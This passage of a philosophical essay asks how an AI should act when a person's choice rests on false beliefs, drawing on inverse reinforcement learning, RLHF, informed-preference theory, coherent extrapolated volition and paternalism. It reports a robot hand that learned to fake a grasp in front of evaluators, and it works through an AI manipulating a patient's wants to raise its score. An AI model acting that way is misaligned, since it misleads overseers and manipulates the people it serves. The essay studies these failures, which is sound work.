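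More observations often help, as the flavourless jar did, but some differences never show up in choices of this kind. Suppose the patient would give up at most 0.9 units of money for jar A. The patient might think A cures with probability 0.9 and value a cure at 1 unit, or think A cures with probability 0.45 and value a cure at 2, since 0.9 × 1 = 0.45 × 2. Halving the patient's probabilities for both jars and doubling the value of a cure leaves the patient's choices unchanged.

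The difference matters once the AI uses its own probabilities. If jar B has side effects worth −1 to the patient, then B is worth 0.8 × 1 − 1 = −0.2 to the first patient and 0.8 × 2 − 1 = 0.6 to the second. The AI should give B only to the second patient.

A bet could help reveal what the patient believes. If they will pay 0.9 for a ticket that pays 1 when jar A cures them, they presumably think the probability of a cure is 0.9. But this assumes that money is worth as much to them when they are well as when they are ill. A patient who expects to have twice as much use for money after recovering would also pay 0.9 at a probability of 0.45. The AI's best option is probably to ask the patient how likely they think a cure is, but then it has to assume that they can put the belief into numbers and will report it honestly.

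Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general result. They divide a person into a reward function, which holds what the person wants, and a planner, which is whatever turns those wants into behaviour, including false beliefs and biases. The learner in their proof already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer can't help. Even then, any reward function at all fits the behaviour if one pairs it with a suitable planner. Applied to the patient, all of these fit:

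- The patient wants to be well and makes mistakes about medicine.
- The patient wants nothing, and would behave this way whatever they wanted.
- The patient wants to perform exactly the acts they perform, one after another, and does so perfectly.
- The patient wants to be ill and always chooses what is worst by their own lights.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits the person gives the person's behaviour when the planner and reward are run together, and a few short instructions turn that behaviour into the second or third explanation above. Those explanations are therefore almost as simple as the simplest one possible. The fourth explanation differs from the first only by two minus signs, one in front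 of the planner and one in front of the reward, so these two are about equally simple.

The proof depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, since the true explanation could be a single character in a language invented for the purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true explanation is much more complex than the silly ones, because it has to include a great deal of detail about human error, but this is only a conjecture. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner would have to reproduce such differences. The sign-reversal result doesn't need the conjecture, and it is enough to show that an AI can't rely on simplicity to determine whether a person wants to be well or ill, which it would need to know before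 giving out medicine.

When a person may hold false beliefs, the same action can plausibly serve opposite goals. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who holds a strong poker hand and calls against Bob, who has been playing very confidently. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect him to win because he seems confident. In both cases she acts sensibly given her beliefs. Examining how her mind reaches the decision could show which goal she has, but only to someone who already knows which parts of the process represent the cards and which represent Bob.

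According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the AI needs "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. It can't get these from observation. People must already share many of them, since they often agree about who is being irrational. Evans and colleagues build some into their method by assuming that diners may choose at random but never prefer what looks worse to them, which rules out the reversed explanation.

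I think this limit is serious but not fatal, since doctors routinely make similar assumptions about their patients. But assumptions differ between people and cultures, so whoever chooses them partly decides what the AI will take the patient to want. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

The assumptions also have to be quite accurate. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) examines the standard models of how wants lead to behaviour, such as perfect choice and the noisy choice that Evans and colleagues use. None of these models reliably recovers what a person wants if the learner is wrong about how the person thinks acts lead to outcomes. Their *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows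 that even very mild errors in the assumed model can produce very large errors in the inferred wants.

An AI that has mostly inferred the right wants may still try to change them. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an AI that gives a small probability, say 5%, to the idea that whatever a person wants after manipulation is what they really want. Leaving the patient alone and providing jar B scores 0.8. The AI could instead persuade the patient to crave soup, which is easy to supply and would be worth 5 to someone who truly wanted it. This would reduce the value of the treatment only to 0.77, so persuasion would score 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 0.77 = 0.98. Persuasion therefore scores higher than leaving the patient alone, which is the problem from the previous section with a different cause.

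### People who judge an AI's conduct

Much of what current AI systems learn about people's wants comes from feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare examples of an AI's behaviour, and developers train the AI towards the behaviour that people prefer. A false belief can distort this feedback just as it distorts a request for a jar.

Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested this in a randomised trial with 211 people, who helped plan an elf's route across a grid to a cookie. Everyone had the same goal, but the researchers told some participants that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. Participants never saw the elf carry out a plan, so they couldn't learn whether it slipped. They rated the risk of slipping, then gave feedback by choosing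 between two routes, dragging parts of a route to new positions and placing obstacles that forced the elf to replan.

The instructions changed how risky people thought the cliff edges were, which changed their feedback. This happened with all three kinds of feedback, whether the map showed grass or ice. Some participants may have taken the warning as a hint about what to do, although Shaheen and colleagues tried to reduce this by wording it as a description of the ground. Nearly all the participants came from one American university, but there is little reason to think that other people would respond differently to slippery cliffs.

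An AI that ignores a person's beliefs could badly misjudge what they want. In the model Shaheen and colleagues used to compute routes, each step carried a penalty of 1 and falling into a hole a penalty of 100. On slippery ground, a person passing a square beside a hole had a one-in-three chance of slipping in. The expected penalty for passing that square is therefore about 33, so a person who believes the ground is slippery should walk up to 33 extra steps to avoid it. An AI that assumes the person knows the ground is stable would see no reason for the detour, and may conclude that they enjoy walking. Shaheen and colleagues cite earlier work by Gong and Zhang in which ignoring such beliefs led to inferred preferences that were the opposite of the real ones.

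People can also be wrong about what the AI itself has done. In an early experiment, developers used people's judgements of short videos to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to hold the ball. Lang and Forré (2025) propose in *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that the AI should model what the evaluators believed they were seeing. If evaluators give the hovering hand 0.9 because they are 90% sure that it holds the ball, then the same calculation as in the jar example shows that a real grasp must be worth 1 to them, and hovering should earn nothing.

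Lang and Forré also work out when ambiguity remains. Suppose that in every video the evaluators believe the hand is holding the ball if and only if it overlaps the ball on the screen. From their ratings, the AI can then learn only the combined value they place on the ball being held and looking held. It can't tell whether they want the ball to be held or to look held until it finds a video in which they believe one is happening without the other.

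Evaluators' exact beliefs are hard to know, so Lang and Forré require only a broader model that covers those beliefs. They suggest that the internal representations of large AI models, adapted to mimic human evaluators, might provide one. The proposal is preliminary, and it requires an AI to represent human mistakes accurately before it can learn human values from people who make those mistakes.

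In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025; journal version 2026), Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues studied people's beliefs about what an AI can do. In their example, a car can take a quick road along a cliff or a slower road well away from it. Someone who thinks the trained car will drive perfectly prefers the cliff road. If the car learns from this preference but drives imperfectly, it may go over the edge.

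A small decision problem in the paper illustrates the same point. The AI chooses between a safe action and a risky one that can lead to a win or a loss. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and the safe action 0. A person who thinks the AI will win 90% of the time values the risky action at 0.8 and recommends it. If the AI actually wins 30% of the time, the risky action is worth −0.4. The person wants the AI to win, just as its designers do, and is wrong only about its skill.

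Dandekar and colleagues proved that the size of such a mismatch limits how much performance an AI can lose because of it. In their simulations, beliefs closer to the ideal usually produced the best results, and assuming that the AI would act perfectly was often a mistake. They also ran a study with three groups of 46 people. They primed one group to see the AI as safe and another to see it as unsafe, and gave a control group no priming. The two primed groups gave different preferences (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The study supports the claim that beliefs about an AI's abilities can influence feedback, but it gives little idea of how much they do in practice.

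Lang and Forré allow for the evaluators' mistakes when interpreting their feedback, while Dandekar and colleagues would make the evaluators' beliefs about what the AI can do more accurate. Telling people the truth seems better where possible, since it doesn't require an accurate model of their errors. It becomes less practical as AI systems do more things that people can't understand even with an explanation.

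### Wanting something that does not exist

So far, each person has wanted something that the AI can also recognise, such as a cure or a ball in a robot's hand. Suppose instead that someone puts out a bowl of rice every evening so that their grandfather's ghost will be at rest. They value his rest at 10, and the rice costs 0.1. The AI gives ghosts a probability of zero, so it calculates that the ghost will never be at rest, with or without the rice. Putting out the rice therefore scores −0.1 and not putting it out scores 0, so the AI stops buying rice.

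The arithmetic follows the rule exactly, but the result is wrong because the correction has removed what the person wanted and put nothing in its place. In the jar example, correcting the belief gave the patient a better way to get what they wanted.

Peter de Blanc described a similar problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He uses "ontology" to mean the set of things and states in an agent's model of the world. If an AI has a goal defined in one model and then adopts a better model, the old goal may no longer refer to anything. De Blanc suggested looking for a translation between the two models in which things in the new one behave as closely as possible to things in the old one, and then using it to restate the goal in terms of the new model.

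De Blanc wrote about an AI's own goals, but the same idea could apply to an AI that takes its goals from a person whose picture of the world differs from its own. In the grandchild's picture, the ghost is at rest after the rice and troubled without it. In the AI's picture, the thing that behaves most like the ghost is probably the grandchild, who is calm after putting out the rice and anxious otherwise. The translation would turn "my grandfather is at rest" into "I feel calm", and the AI could then replace the rice with a sedative. The grandchild would rightly say that this was never the point. Honouring the grandfather's memory seems a closer translation, but choosing it requires a judgement about what the ritual means to the grandchild, which matching patterns of behaviour doesn't provide.

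John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that people's values concern variables in their own models of the world, many of which they never observe directly. He treats ghosts as an extreme case. A parent who wants a child to be happy, for example, sees smiles and school reports but never the happiness itself. Because the parent can't point to happiness, an AI with a different model has to find what in its own model, if anything, corresponds to the parent's idea of it.

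De Font-Reaulx's distinction helps with some of these cases. Suppose the patient wants jar A because they believe it will flush out toxins that don't exist. If the patient cares about the toxins only because they want to be well, the AI can disregard the toxins, keep the aim of making the patient well, and again choose jar B. The separation fails when a person values something nonexistent for its own sake, because there is no further aim for the AI to serve instead.

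Beliefs about God are even harder to handle, because people disagree about whether they are mistaken. Suppose a patient believes that God forbids the medicine in jar B, and values disobeying God at −100. If the AI assigns probability p to such a God existing, jar B scores 0.8 − 100p and jar A scores 0.1. The AI should hand over jar B if p is below 0.007 and jar A if it is above. A medical trial cannot measure p. An AI that acts on its own probabilities therefore needs an opinion about God before it can choose a jar, and its makers would have to defend that opinion to the patient.

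## Acting on what the person would want with true beliefs

The patient who thinks God forbids jar B holds a belief that the AI can't test. Instead of weighing its own probability against the patient's, the AI could consider what the patient would want if they were well informed and reasoned well. On this idealising view, a person's present beliefs and wants are only a starting point. They shape the informed version of the person, whose wants the AI acts on. These wants are the informed preferences on Gabriel's list of targets.

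### From Brandt to Harsanyi

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it survives the person repeatedly and vividly imagining the relevant facts. Someone who has avoided dogs since one bit them in childhood might lose the aversion after repeatedly picturing how rarely dogs bite.

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi describes Ron, who has pneumonia and wants a medicine that doesn't work against it. Ron's informed preference, the one he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it, is for the medicine that works. Harsanyi calls Ron's actual preference mistaken and argues that ethics and welfare economics should go by the informed one. Ron's own wishes still determine what is good for him, so nobody has to impose a list of good things on him.

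A person who knows the facts may still face a hard choice. A drug addict may know exactly what the drug does to their health and family, and also how much they enjoy it and how unpleasant stopping would be. Harsanyi would accept whatever the addict decides after careful thought, even if the addict then gives in to the next urge. Sigmund Freud refused strong painkillers during his last illness because he preferred to think clearly, even in torment, and his doctors could not have inferred that preference from what they knew about the drugs.

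Harsanyi also excludes preferences that he considers spurious, such as a neurotic's wish to wash their hands many times a day, or a taste that people talk themselves into because it is fashionable. The hand-washer may already know everything about germs, so an AI following Harsanyi would have to do more than supply facts. It would need some other way to tell which preferences are genuine.

*Utility, informed preference, or happiness* argues that Harsanyi's reasons for moving from actual to informed preferences, if followed through, imply that happiness is what ultimately matters. Harsanyi rejects that conclusion, arguing that people want real success and real love, not the illusion of them. An AI that aimed only at happiness could leave the patient ill as long as they were content.

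### Railton's adviser

A person's informed self may want things that suit only that informed self. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving theorems. The informed self's wish to work on a hard problem has little to do with a good life for the labourer.

The philosopher Peter Railton avoided this in 1986 by making the informed self an adviser. On his account, what is good for a person is what their informed self would want them to want in their actual situation. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) examines Railton's example of Lonnie, who feels unwell and wants milk. An informed Lonnie would know that clear liquids would help and milk would not, so he would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids.

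Shemmer objects that the adviser needs a standard for giving advice. If informed Lonnie wanted leisure for himself and hard work for the actual Lonnie, people would suspect informed Lonnie of spite rather than conclude that hard work is good for the actual Lonnie. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent doesn't help, because a benevolent person wants what is good for someone, and the adviser was supposed to define what is good for them.

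Shemmer suggests requiring only that someone the actual person has good reason to trust could see the justification for the advice. Suppose the informed self converts to a religion, and the facts permit the conversion but don't require it. The informed self then can't justify telling the actual person to convert. By the same reasoning, an informed patient who happened to stop believing that God forbids jar B could not simply tell the actual patient to take it.

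Zhuang's own objection concerns things people value for their own sake. Lonnie's drink is only a means to health, so the adviser's choice is easy to predict. But suppose David, miserable in a foreign country, turns on the radio and hears only dull news while a music festival takes place near his apartment. Would an informed David want him to go to the festival?

- If only the informed David can say, then what is good for David rests on his own opinion after all, and the definition is circular.
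- If others can predict the answer from David's present tastes, it depends on his present state of mind. It also misses people who have never heard music but would love it.
- If they predict it from the tastes he would acquire, it is unclear why these should matter to a David who feels nothing for music now.

Zhuang presents this as a problem for Railton's attempt to ground value in natural facts, but an AI that has to predict what David would want faces the same three options. The third seems the least troubling. Sobel (2009) points out in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that people don't feel alienated from something good just because they didn't know they would like it. Parents tell children to try a food because they might like it, and travellers ask locals which restaurants are good.

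### Fred and the two boxes

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky turned the idealising position into a proposal for what a very powerful AI should do. The essay starts with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but his helper knows the diamond is in box B.

Handing over box A would disappoint Fred, since he asked for it only because he thought it held the diamond. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. The helper could tell Fred that the diamond is in box B, let him look inside, hand him box B or quietly move the diamond into box A. Moving the diamond resembles improving jar A to match the patient's belief, but the helper would do it to get Fred the diamond, not to make his guess correct.

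Working out which box Fred would choose takes one extra fact, but Yudkowsky's proposal for humanity takes far more. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to "the people we wished we were" and had developed further together. It would act where these wishes agree. Yudkowsky's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes knowing more as knowing everything the AI knows, so an AI with false beliefs would pass them on to the imagined people.

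The 2004 essay uses three measures of how far the AI can trust such an extrapolation.

- **Spread** is how unpredictable the result is. If there is a 30% chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow, their wish about the banana has some spread.
- **Muddle** is how far the person's wishes contradict each other. Fred's wish is muddled if he refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, refuses to discuss what to do if he is wrong, and would still be indignant to find box A empty.
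- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At a short distance they would readily agree. At a medium distance they would need long education and argument first, and at a long distance they would find the result incomprehensible.

All three weaken the case for bringing something about faster than they weaken the case for preventing something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

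The essay gives no formula for this, but a simple one shows the idea. Suppose each step of distance halves the strength of a "yes" but reduces the strength of a "no" by only a tenth. After three steps, a "yes" that began at 0.8 falls to 0.8 × 0.5³ = 0.1, while a "no" that began at 0.8 falls only to 0.8 × 0.9³ = 0.58. If the AI acts only above 0.5, it protects the cheesecakes and makes no more of them. When spread and muddle are too great, a young AI of this kind leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or shuts down in a controlled way.

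Agreement between people depends on how strong and clear their preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a mild, muddled one held by 60%. In a remark quoted in the LessWrong entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky adds that where people's wishes could develop in several directions, the AI should keep acceptable options open rather than choose between them.

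Yudkowsky preferred extrapolating people's wishes to giving the AI a fixed list of moral principles, because whoever wrote the list might be wrong. People once accepted slavery, and something that seems harmless now may horrify future people as much as slavery horrifies us. His examples include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. The extrapolation is also open to correction. If people's extrapolated wishes were for some other arrangement, the AI would replace itself with that or shut down.

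### When information changes what someone values

Many cases need only the change of probabilities described in the previous section. In a comment under *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong article, Yudkowsky considers someone about to drink a glass of bleach. An accurate model of this person would predict that they will drink it. Once the AI has separated the person's beliefs from their values, it can rerun the decision with its own beliefs about the world and find that they want water.

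The idealising position goes further by letting the wants change as well:

choose the act with the highest Σ P_AI(outcome | act) × W_informed person(outcome)

Suppose that jar B still cures with probability 0.8, but that anyone who takes it will need a carer every day. The patient knows this and rates needing a carer at −0.9. Jar B is then worth 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 under the true probabilities, and jar A is worth 0.1, so an AI that corrects only probabilities chooses jar A. But if the patient spent a week with people who have carers, they might come to rate needing one at −0.3. Jar B would then be worth 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and an AI following the patient's informed preferences would choose it.

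If the patient minded only how living with a carer would feel, they were merely wrong about a fact. But if they minded depending on other people as such, the week changed something they valued for its own sake.

Harsanyi describes a similar change. Someone who had a bad teacher may dislike a stranger years later because the stranger has the teacher's accent. The dislike might well fade if a friend pointed out where it came from, even though it isn't a means to anything.

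In Yudkowsky's hardest case, Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people. This is a rationalisation, because Fred actually hates Steve. But Fred believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. With less hatred, he would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition and puts this extrapolation at a medium distance. Correcting Fred's beliefs about Steve would not be enough to change his decision, because it never depended on them.

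Most people would agree that Fred's wish to be free of hatred should take priority over his other wish, but the reason isn't obvious. It takes priority partly because it is a wish about what kind of person to be. Someone brought up to think pity is weakness might wish just as sincerely to be rid of their pity, and a rule that favours such wishes would then strengthen their cruelty. Yudkowsky could reply that this person would change their mind if they learned more. He may be right, but that is a prediction about people, and it doesn't follow from what it means to be informed.

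### Can one adviser know every life?

John Stuart Mill compared ways of living by asking which one people would prefer if they were fully acquainted with both. David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) doubted that anyone could be acquainted with all the lives open to a person. In Sobel's example, an adviser who has already experienced many possible first kisses can't experience the next one as someone who has never been kissed would.

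According to Norlin's (1995) review, Rosati argues that choosing how to live can also mean choosing one's character. Tasting liquorice ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes, so they can taste peach next and compare. But someone choosing between a life of sympathy for others and a life of obtuseness is choosing which sensibilities to develop. To appreciate both lives fully, the adviser would have to change so completely between them that no stable personality would be left to prefer either.

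Norlin replies that Rosati shows this problem to be difficult but not impossible. Defenders could also require the adviser to know only as much as the person is capable of knowing. That would be enough for the two jars example, which doesn't require comparing every possible life.

Yudkowsky suggests that the AI could predict how each life would affect a person without living any of them. He doesn't think it should simply adopt the feelings it predicts. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he doesn't want the AI to treat that as a reason to give him some. This answers Sobel's worry about experience, though the AI still needs a rule for which reactions count. Experience alone can't provide that rule, because David's love of music after his first concert seems to count and a love of heroin after the first dose does not.

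In a different reply, crazy88, a co-author of the article on ideal advisers, proposed replacing the single adviser with a parliament of simulated versions of the person who have developed along different paths. The versions vote and trade with one another, and none of them has to know every life the person could lead. One reader asked why a parliament should settle conflicts within a person when people don't accept it as a final answer to conflicts between persons. The result also depends on the parliament's rules. Suppose three of five versions prefer jar B by 0.1 each and two prefer jar A by 0.6 each. Jar B wins by three to two if each version has one vote, but jar A wins by 1.2 to 0.3 if the AI adds up the strength of their preferences.

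Sobel also worried that an adviser used to a nearly perfect life might decide that the actual person would be better off dead. Yudkowsky attributes this to the human habit of judging outcomes as gains or losses from one's present position, with losses felt about twice as strongly. If the adviser's life is worth 100, the person's 5 and death 0, the adviser sees the person's life as a loss of 95, even though it is better than death. An adviser that judged each outcome by its own value would not make this mistake.

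### Why should the informed self have authority?

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) raises a more basic objection. Many defenders of informed preferences think that things are good for a person because the person wants them. Enoch asks why they don't then go by what the person actually wants. If someone wants to know the time, it makes sense to clean their watch, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, every reading would be right and there would be no reason to repair it. Likewise, improving a person's wants makes sense only if what is good for the person doesn't depend on those wants. Enoch grants that informed preferences give more plausible answers than actual ones, but he thinks that adjusting a theory until it gives plausible answers is ad hoc.

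Sobel replies with an analogy to ice cream tasting. Careful testers have people cleanse their palates between flavours and vary the order of tasting. Their only aim is for each person to taste the flavours as they really are, and they don't know in advance which one someone will like best. Similarly, a desire based on a false picture of something is, in a sense, not a desire for that thing as it is. Someone who cares about people's desires therefore has a reason to prefer informed ones, without supposing that anything is good independently of desire. Enoch's *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* rejects this reply.

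Sobel's reply seems right for Ron, Lonnie and the patient, who each have a false picture of what they are asking for. It supports less of Yudkowsky's proposal, because becoming kinder, for instance, doesn't obviously give someone a more accurate picture of a medicine.

An AI's designers can avoid Enoch's question if they treat informed preferences as evidence of what is good for the patient, since the preferences then have something to track. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* takes roughly this approach to Yudkowsky's proposal, treating it as a way for an AI to find out what is valuable rather than as a definition of value. But designers who treat informed preferences as the standard for what is good for the patient still need an answer like Sobel's.

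Rosati adds that a person may not care what the adviser wants. For example, the adviser may need empathy to fully understand how rudeness affects the person's friends. But a person without empathy may be no more moved by that adviser's wishes than someone who hates chocolate is by imagining a self who craves it. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that people are motivated partly by their ideals. On this view, a person who lacks empathy but would like to have it has a reason to listen to the adviser, though one who is happy without it still does not.

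### Different idealisations, different answers

Even if people agree to follow a person's informed self, there may be more than one. A patient who meets people cured by a harsh treatment and later visits a hospice might end up wanting to fight the illness, however harsh the treatment. If the visits came in the opposite order, the patient would know the same facts but might want comfort above all.

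Designers could let the patient choose how the AI works out what they would want with true beliefs. But a patient with false beliefs may choose badly, for example by ruling out any source that disagrees with their church. It seems better to use the procedure the patient would choose if they were informed, but to find that out the AI must already have a procedure for informing them. Checking whether the informed patient approves of the procedure afterwards doesn't help much, because a successfully brainwashed person would approve of the brainwashing.

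In practice, the AI can look for what the different versions of the person have in common. If 97 of 100 plausible versions of the patient would avoid bleach and 55 would choose jar B over jar A, the AI has good grounds to keep the patient from the bleach and poor grounds to insist on jar B. Yudkowsky's measure of spread can be used to judge how much the versions agree. However, this approach will often leave the AI without an answer where the person most needs one.

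### Standards instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the assumption that even a single person's preferences are basic. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, often at the moment of choosing. The values can be too different to combine into one score, and the preferences change over time and between contexts. Expected utility theory also does not determine which preferences are acceptable. Someone could know exactly how much an act would hurt a neighbour and still want to do it.

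Freud's choice shows why more information may not be enough to settle what a person would want. Suppose one treatment scores 8 for a clear head and 2 for pain relief, and another scores 3 and 9. If a clear head has weight w and pain relief has weight 1 − w, the first treatment is worth 2 + 6w and the second is worth 9 − 6w, so the first is better when w is above about 0.58. Freud evidently gave a clear head a high weight. Another patient might know all the same facts but have no settled weight within the range from 0.4 to 0.7. That patient has no informed preference between the treatments for an AI to discover. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an AI could represent such cases with ranges of values, or with rankings that leave some options unranked.

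They still think learning a reward function from people can work for narrow tasks, where people are willing to trade one value off against another. For other tasks, they would rely on the standards negotiated for each AI's social role. Their approach would have many AI systems with different standards, whereas Yudkowsky imagined one powerful system acting on the combined wishes of humanity.

Relying on agreed standards has a clear advantage in the two jars case, since a pharmacist doesn't need a theory of the patient's ideal self to know to explain the figures. But a good pharmacist explains them because the patient might choose differently once informed, so the standard still depends partly on informed preferences. Agreed standards can also be mistaken, as when doctors in many countries thought it right to hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient.

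### Language models and unstated preferences

If people construct their preferences, an AI could help them do it well. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a method in which a language model leads someone through a conversation about how an AI agent should behave, prompting them to reflect and to refine their account step by step. The method draws on consumer research in which people gave more stable answers after thinking about trade-offs or other points of view.

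This is close to eliciting an informed preference, but reflection alone does not give a person new information. The conversation could help a patient decide how much they would mind having a carer, but they would not learn that jar A rarely works unless the model also supplied the figures.

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) tested whether language models can discover preferences that a user hasn't mentioned. In three tasks, the models talked to a simulated user and then gave a personalised response. Other AI models played the user and judged the result. The tested models could generally uncover the hidden preferences, though their success varied considerably with the task. Because the preferences already existed, the test is closer to finding out that Fred wants a diamond than to working out what he would want after learning something new.

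An AI might ask a language model what the patient would prefer instead of talking to the patient, but the answer may be unreliable. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) checked whether models' judgements about single items matched their judgements about pairs of offers, and found that the answers depended on how the question was asked and which model answered it. One wording might imply that the patient would pay $50 to avoid a side effect, and another that they would pay $200. People are inconsistent too, and the study does not establish whether models are worse. It recommends checking models' answers against those of real people where possible, which here would mean explaining the true figures to the patient and asking which jar they want.

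## Correcting, overriding or going along with a mistaken choice

There are three main ways to respond to a choice that rests on a false belief. One is to correct the belief, for example by explaining the figures to a patient who wants the wrong jar and then asking again.

An AI that complies hands over jar A without comment, because the patient will live with the result and may have reasons the AI doesn't know about. An AI that overrides the choice refuses to supply jar A or substitutes jar B, because the patient wants a cure and jar A probably won't provide one. An AI that informs and defers makes sure the patient has heard the true figures, then does as they ask.

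Overriding someone for their own good is paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) defines an act as paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because whoever does it believes the person will benefit. Lying counts as interference, as does withholding information the person has a right to. Swapping the jars in secret is therefore paternalistic even though the AI uses no force. Openly refusing to supply jar A is harder to classify, and much depends on whether the patient can get it elsewhere. The patient can still buy jar A if a chatbot won't recommend it, but not if the AI runs the only pharmacy in town and refuses to sell it.

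### Mill's bridge

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that if someone starts to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them, a bystander may seize them and turn them back without really infringing their liberty. His reason was that liberty consists in doing what one desires, and this person does not desire to fall into the river.

Mill's next sentence greatly limits this. When there is a danger of harm but no certainty, only the person crossing can judge whether their reason is worth the risk. The bystander should then only warn them, unless they are a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to think properly.

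Neither of Mill's conditions for using force holds for the jars. There is time to talk, and jar A still cures one patient in ten, so Mill would have the AI warn the person and then hand it over. He took the same view of poisons. The law may require a warning label, because the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the contents are poisonous. But requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale would make poison expensive, and sometimes impossible to get, for people with a legitimate use for it. An AI that refused jar A to everyone who couldn't justify the request would be imposing a similar requirement.

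Mill was probably too confident that anyone buying poison would want a label warning of the danger. Some patients don't want to hear their chances, and telling them anyway overrides their choice not to know. An AI can at least ask first.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version of the bridge example, the man speaks only Japanese, so nobody present can warn him. A soft paternalist would stop him to find out whether he knows the bridge is damaged. If he knows and still wants to cross, even to die, the soft paternalist would let him go. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop him anyway.

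People can also disagree about which kinds of mistake justify interfering. A weak paternalist, in the encyclopedia's terms, would interfere with the means people choose but not with their ends. He may restrain someone who is about to jump from a window because he believes he will float gently down, but not someone who is jumping because he thinks spontaneity is important. A strong paternalist may interfere in both cases.

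A weak paternalist could refuse to give the patient jar A even after explaining the figures, because jar A is a poor means to the patient's own end. A soft paternalist could not refuse once the patient knew the figures and was choosing freely. An AI can therefore accept everything the patient wants and still override them, by substituting its own probabilities for theirs and acting on the result without asking.

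The philosopher Joel Feinberg's form of soft paternalism is close to informing a person and then deferring to their choice. On his view, when someone isn't choosing fully voluntarily, others may give them information or point out faults in their reasoning. If the person then chooses voluntarily, others must respect the choice.

It is less clear what counts as being informed. Suppose the patient is told that jar A cures one person in ten but doesn't believe it, because they think the drug company rigged the trials. *Misaligned hope and conviction in health care* describes a "thin view" of consent, on which a patient only has to comprehend certain facts, such as that an operation involves a general anaesthetic or how likely a treatment is to work. This patient meets that standard because they understand the figure they reject. A stricter standard could require them to accept the figure. But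 the AI could then treat patients as uninformed for as long as they disagreed with it, so a requirement to defer to informed patients would barely limit what it could do.

### Refused blood transfusions

Jehovah's Witnesses often refuse blood transfusions, even when they need one to survive, because they believe that the Bible forbids consuming blood. *Jehovah's Witnesses and autonomy* (Bock, 2012) cites a figure of about a thousand deaths a year as a result. *Ethics in the operating room*, a systematic review, reports that all the papers it covers on the subject describe a conflict between doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. American patients have a legal right to refuse.

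In 1997 Julian Savulescu and Richard Momeyer argued that consent should rest on rational beliefs, not just on information. In their view, people who act on irrational beliefs are less autonomous, so a doctor who goes along with such beliefs does not fully respect the patient's autonomy. Information does little for someone who reasons badly about it, so doctors should help patients reason as well as tell them the facts. This is a good argument for an AI to do more than recite figures. If the patient trusts jar A because it cured a neighbour, the AI should explain why a single recovery is weak evidence.

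Savulescu and Momeyer found the Witnesses' beliefs irrational in two ways. They thought the Witnesses' literal reading of the Bible ignored evidence, including the historical setting of the texts. They also thought it inconsistent to refuse blood while drinking the "blood" of Christ at communion, or while accepting St Paul's teaching that believers should live by faith and not be slaves to the law.

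Bock replies that Witnesses regard communion wine as a symbol, and that Paul himself passed on the instruction to abstain from blood. These replies about consistency are persuasive. He also defends holding beliefs firmly, arguing that scientists would get little done if they examined every anomaly, and that ordinary Witnesses may reasonably defer to scholars they trust. His reply about evidence is weaker, because he suggests that only evidence from God or the afterlife could change a Witness's mind, which partly concedes the point. He also accepts that a religion that expels members for discussing their beliefs with outsiders is not rational.

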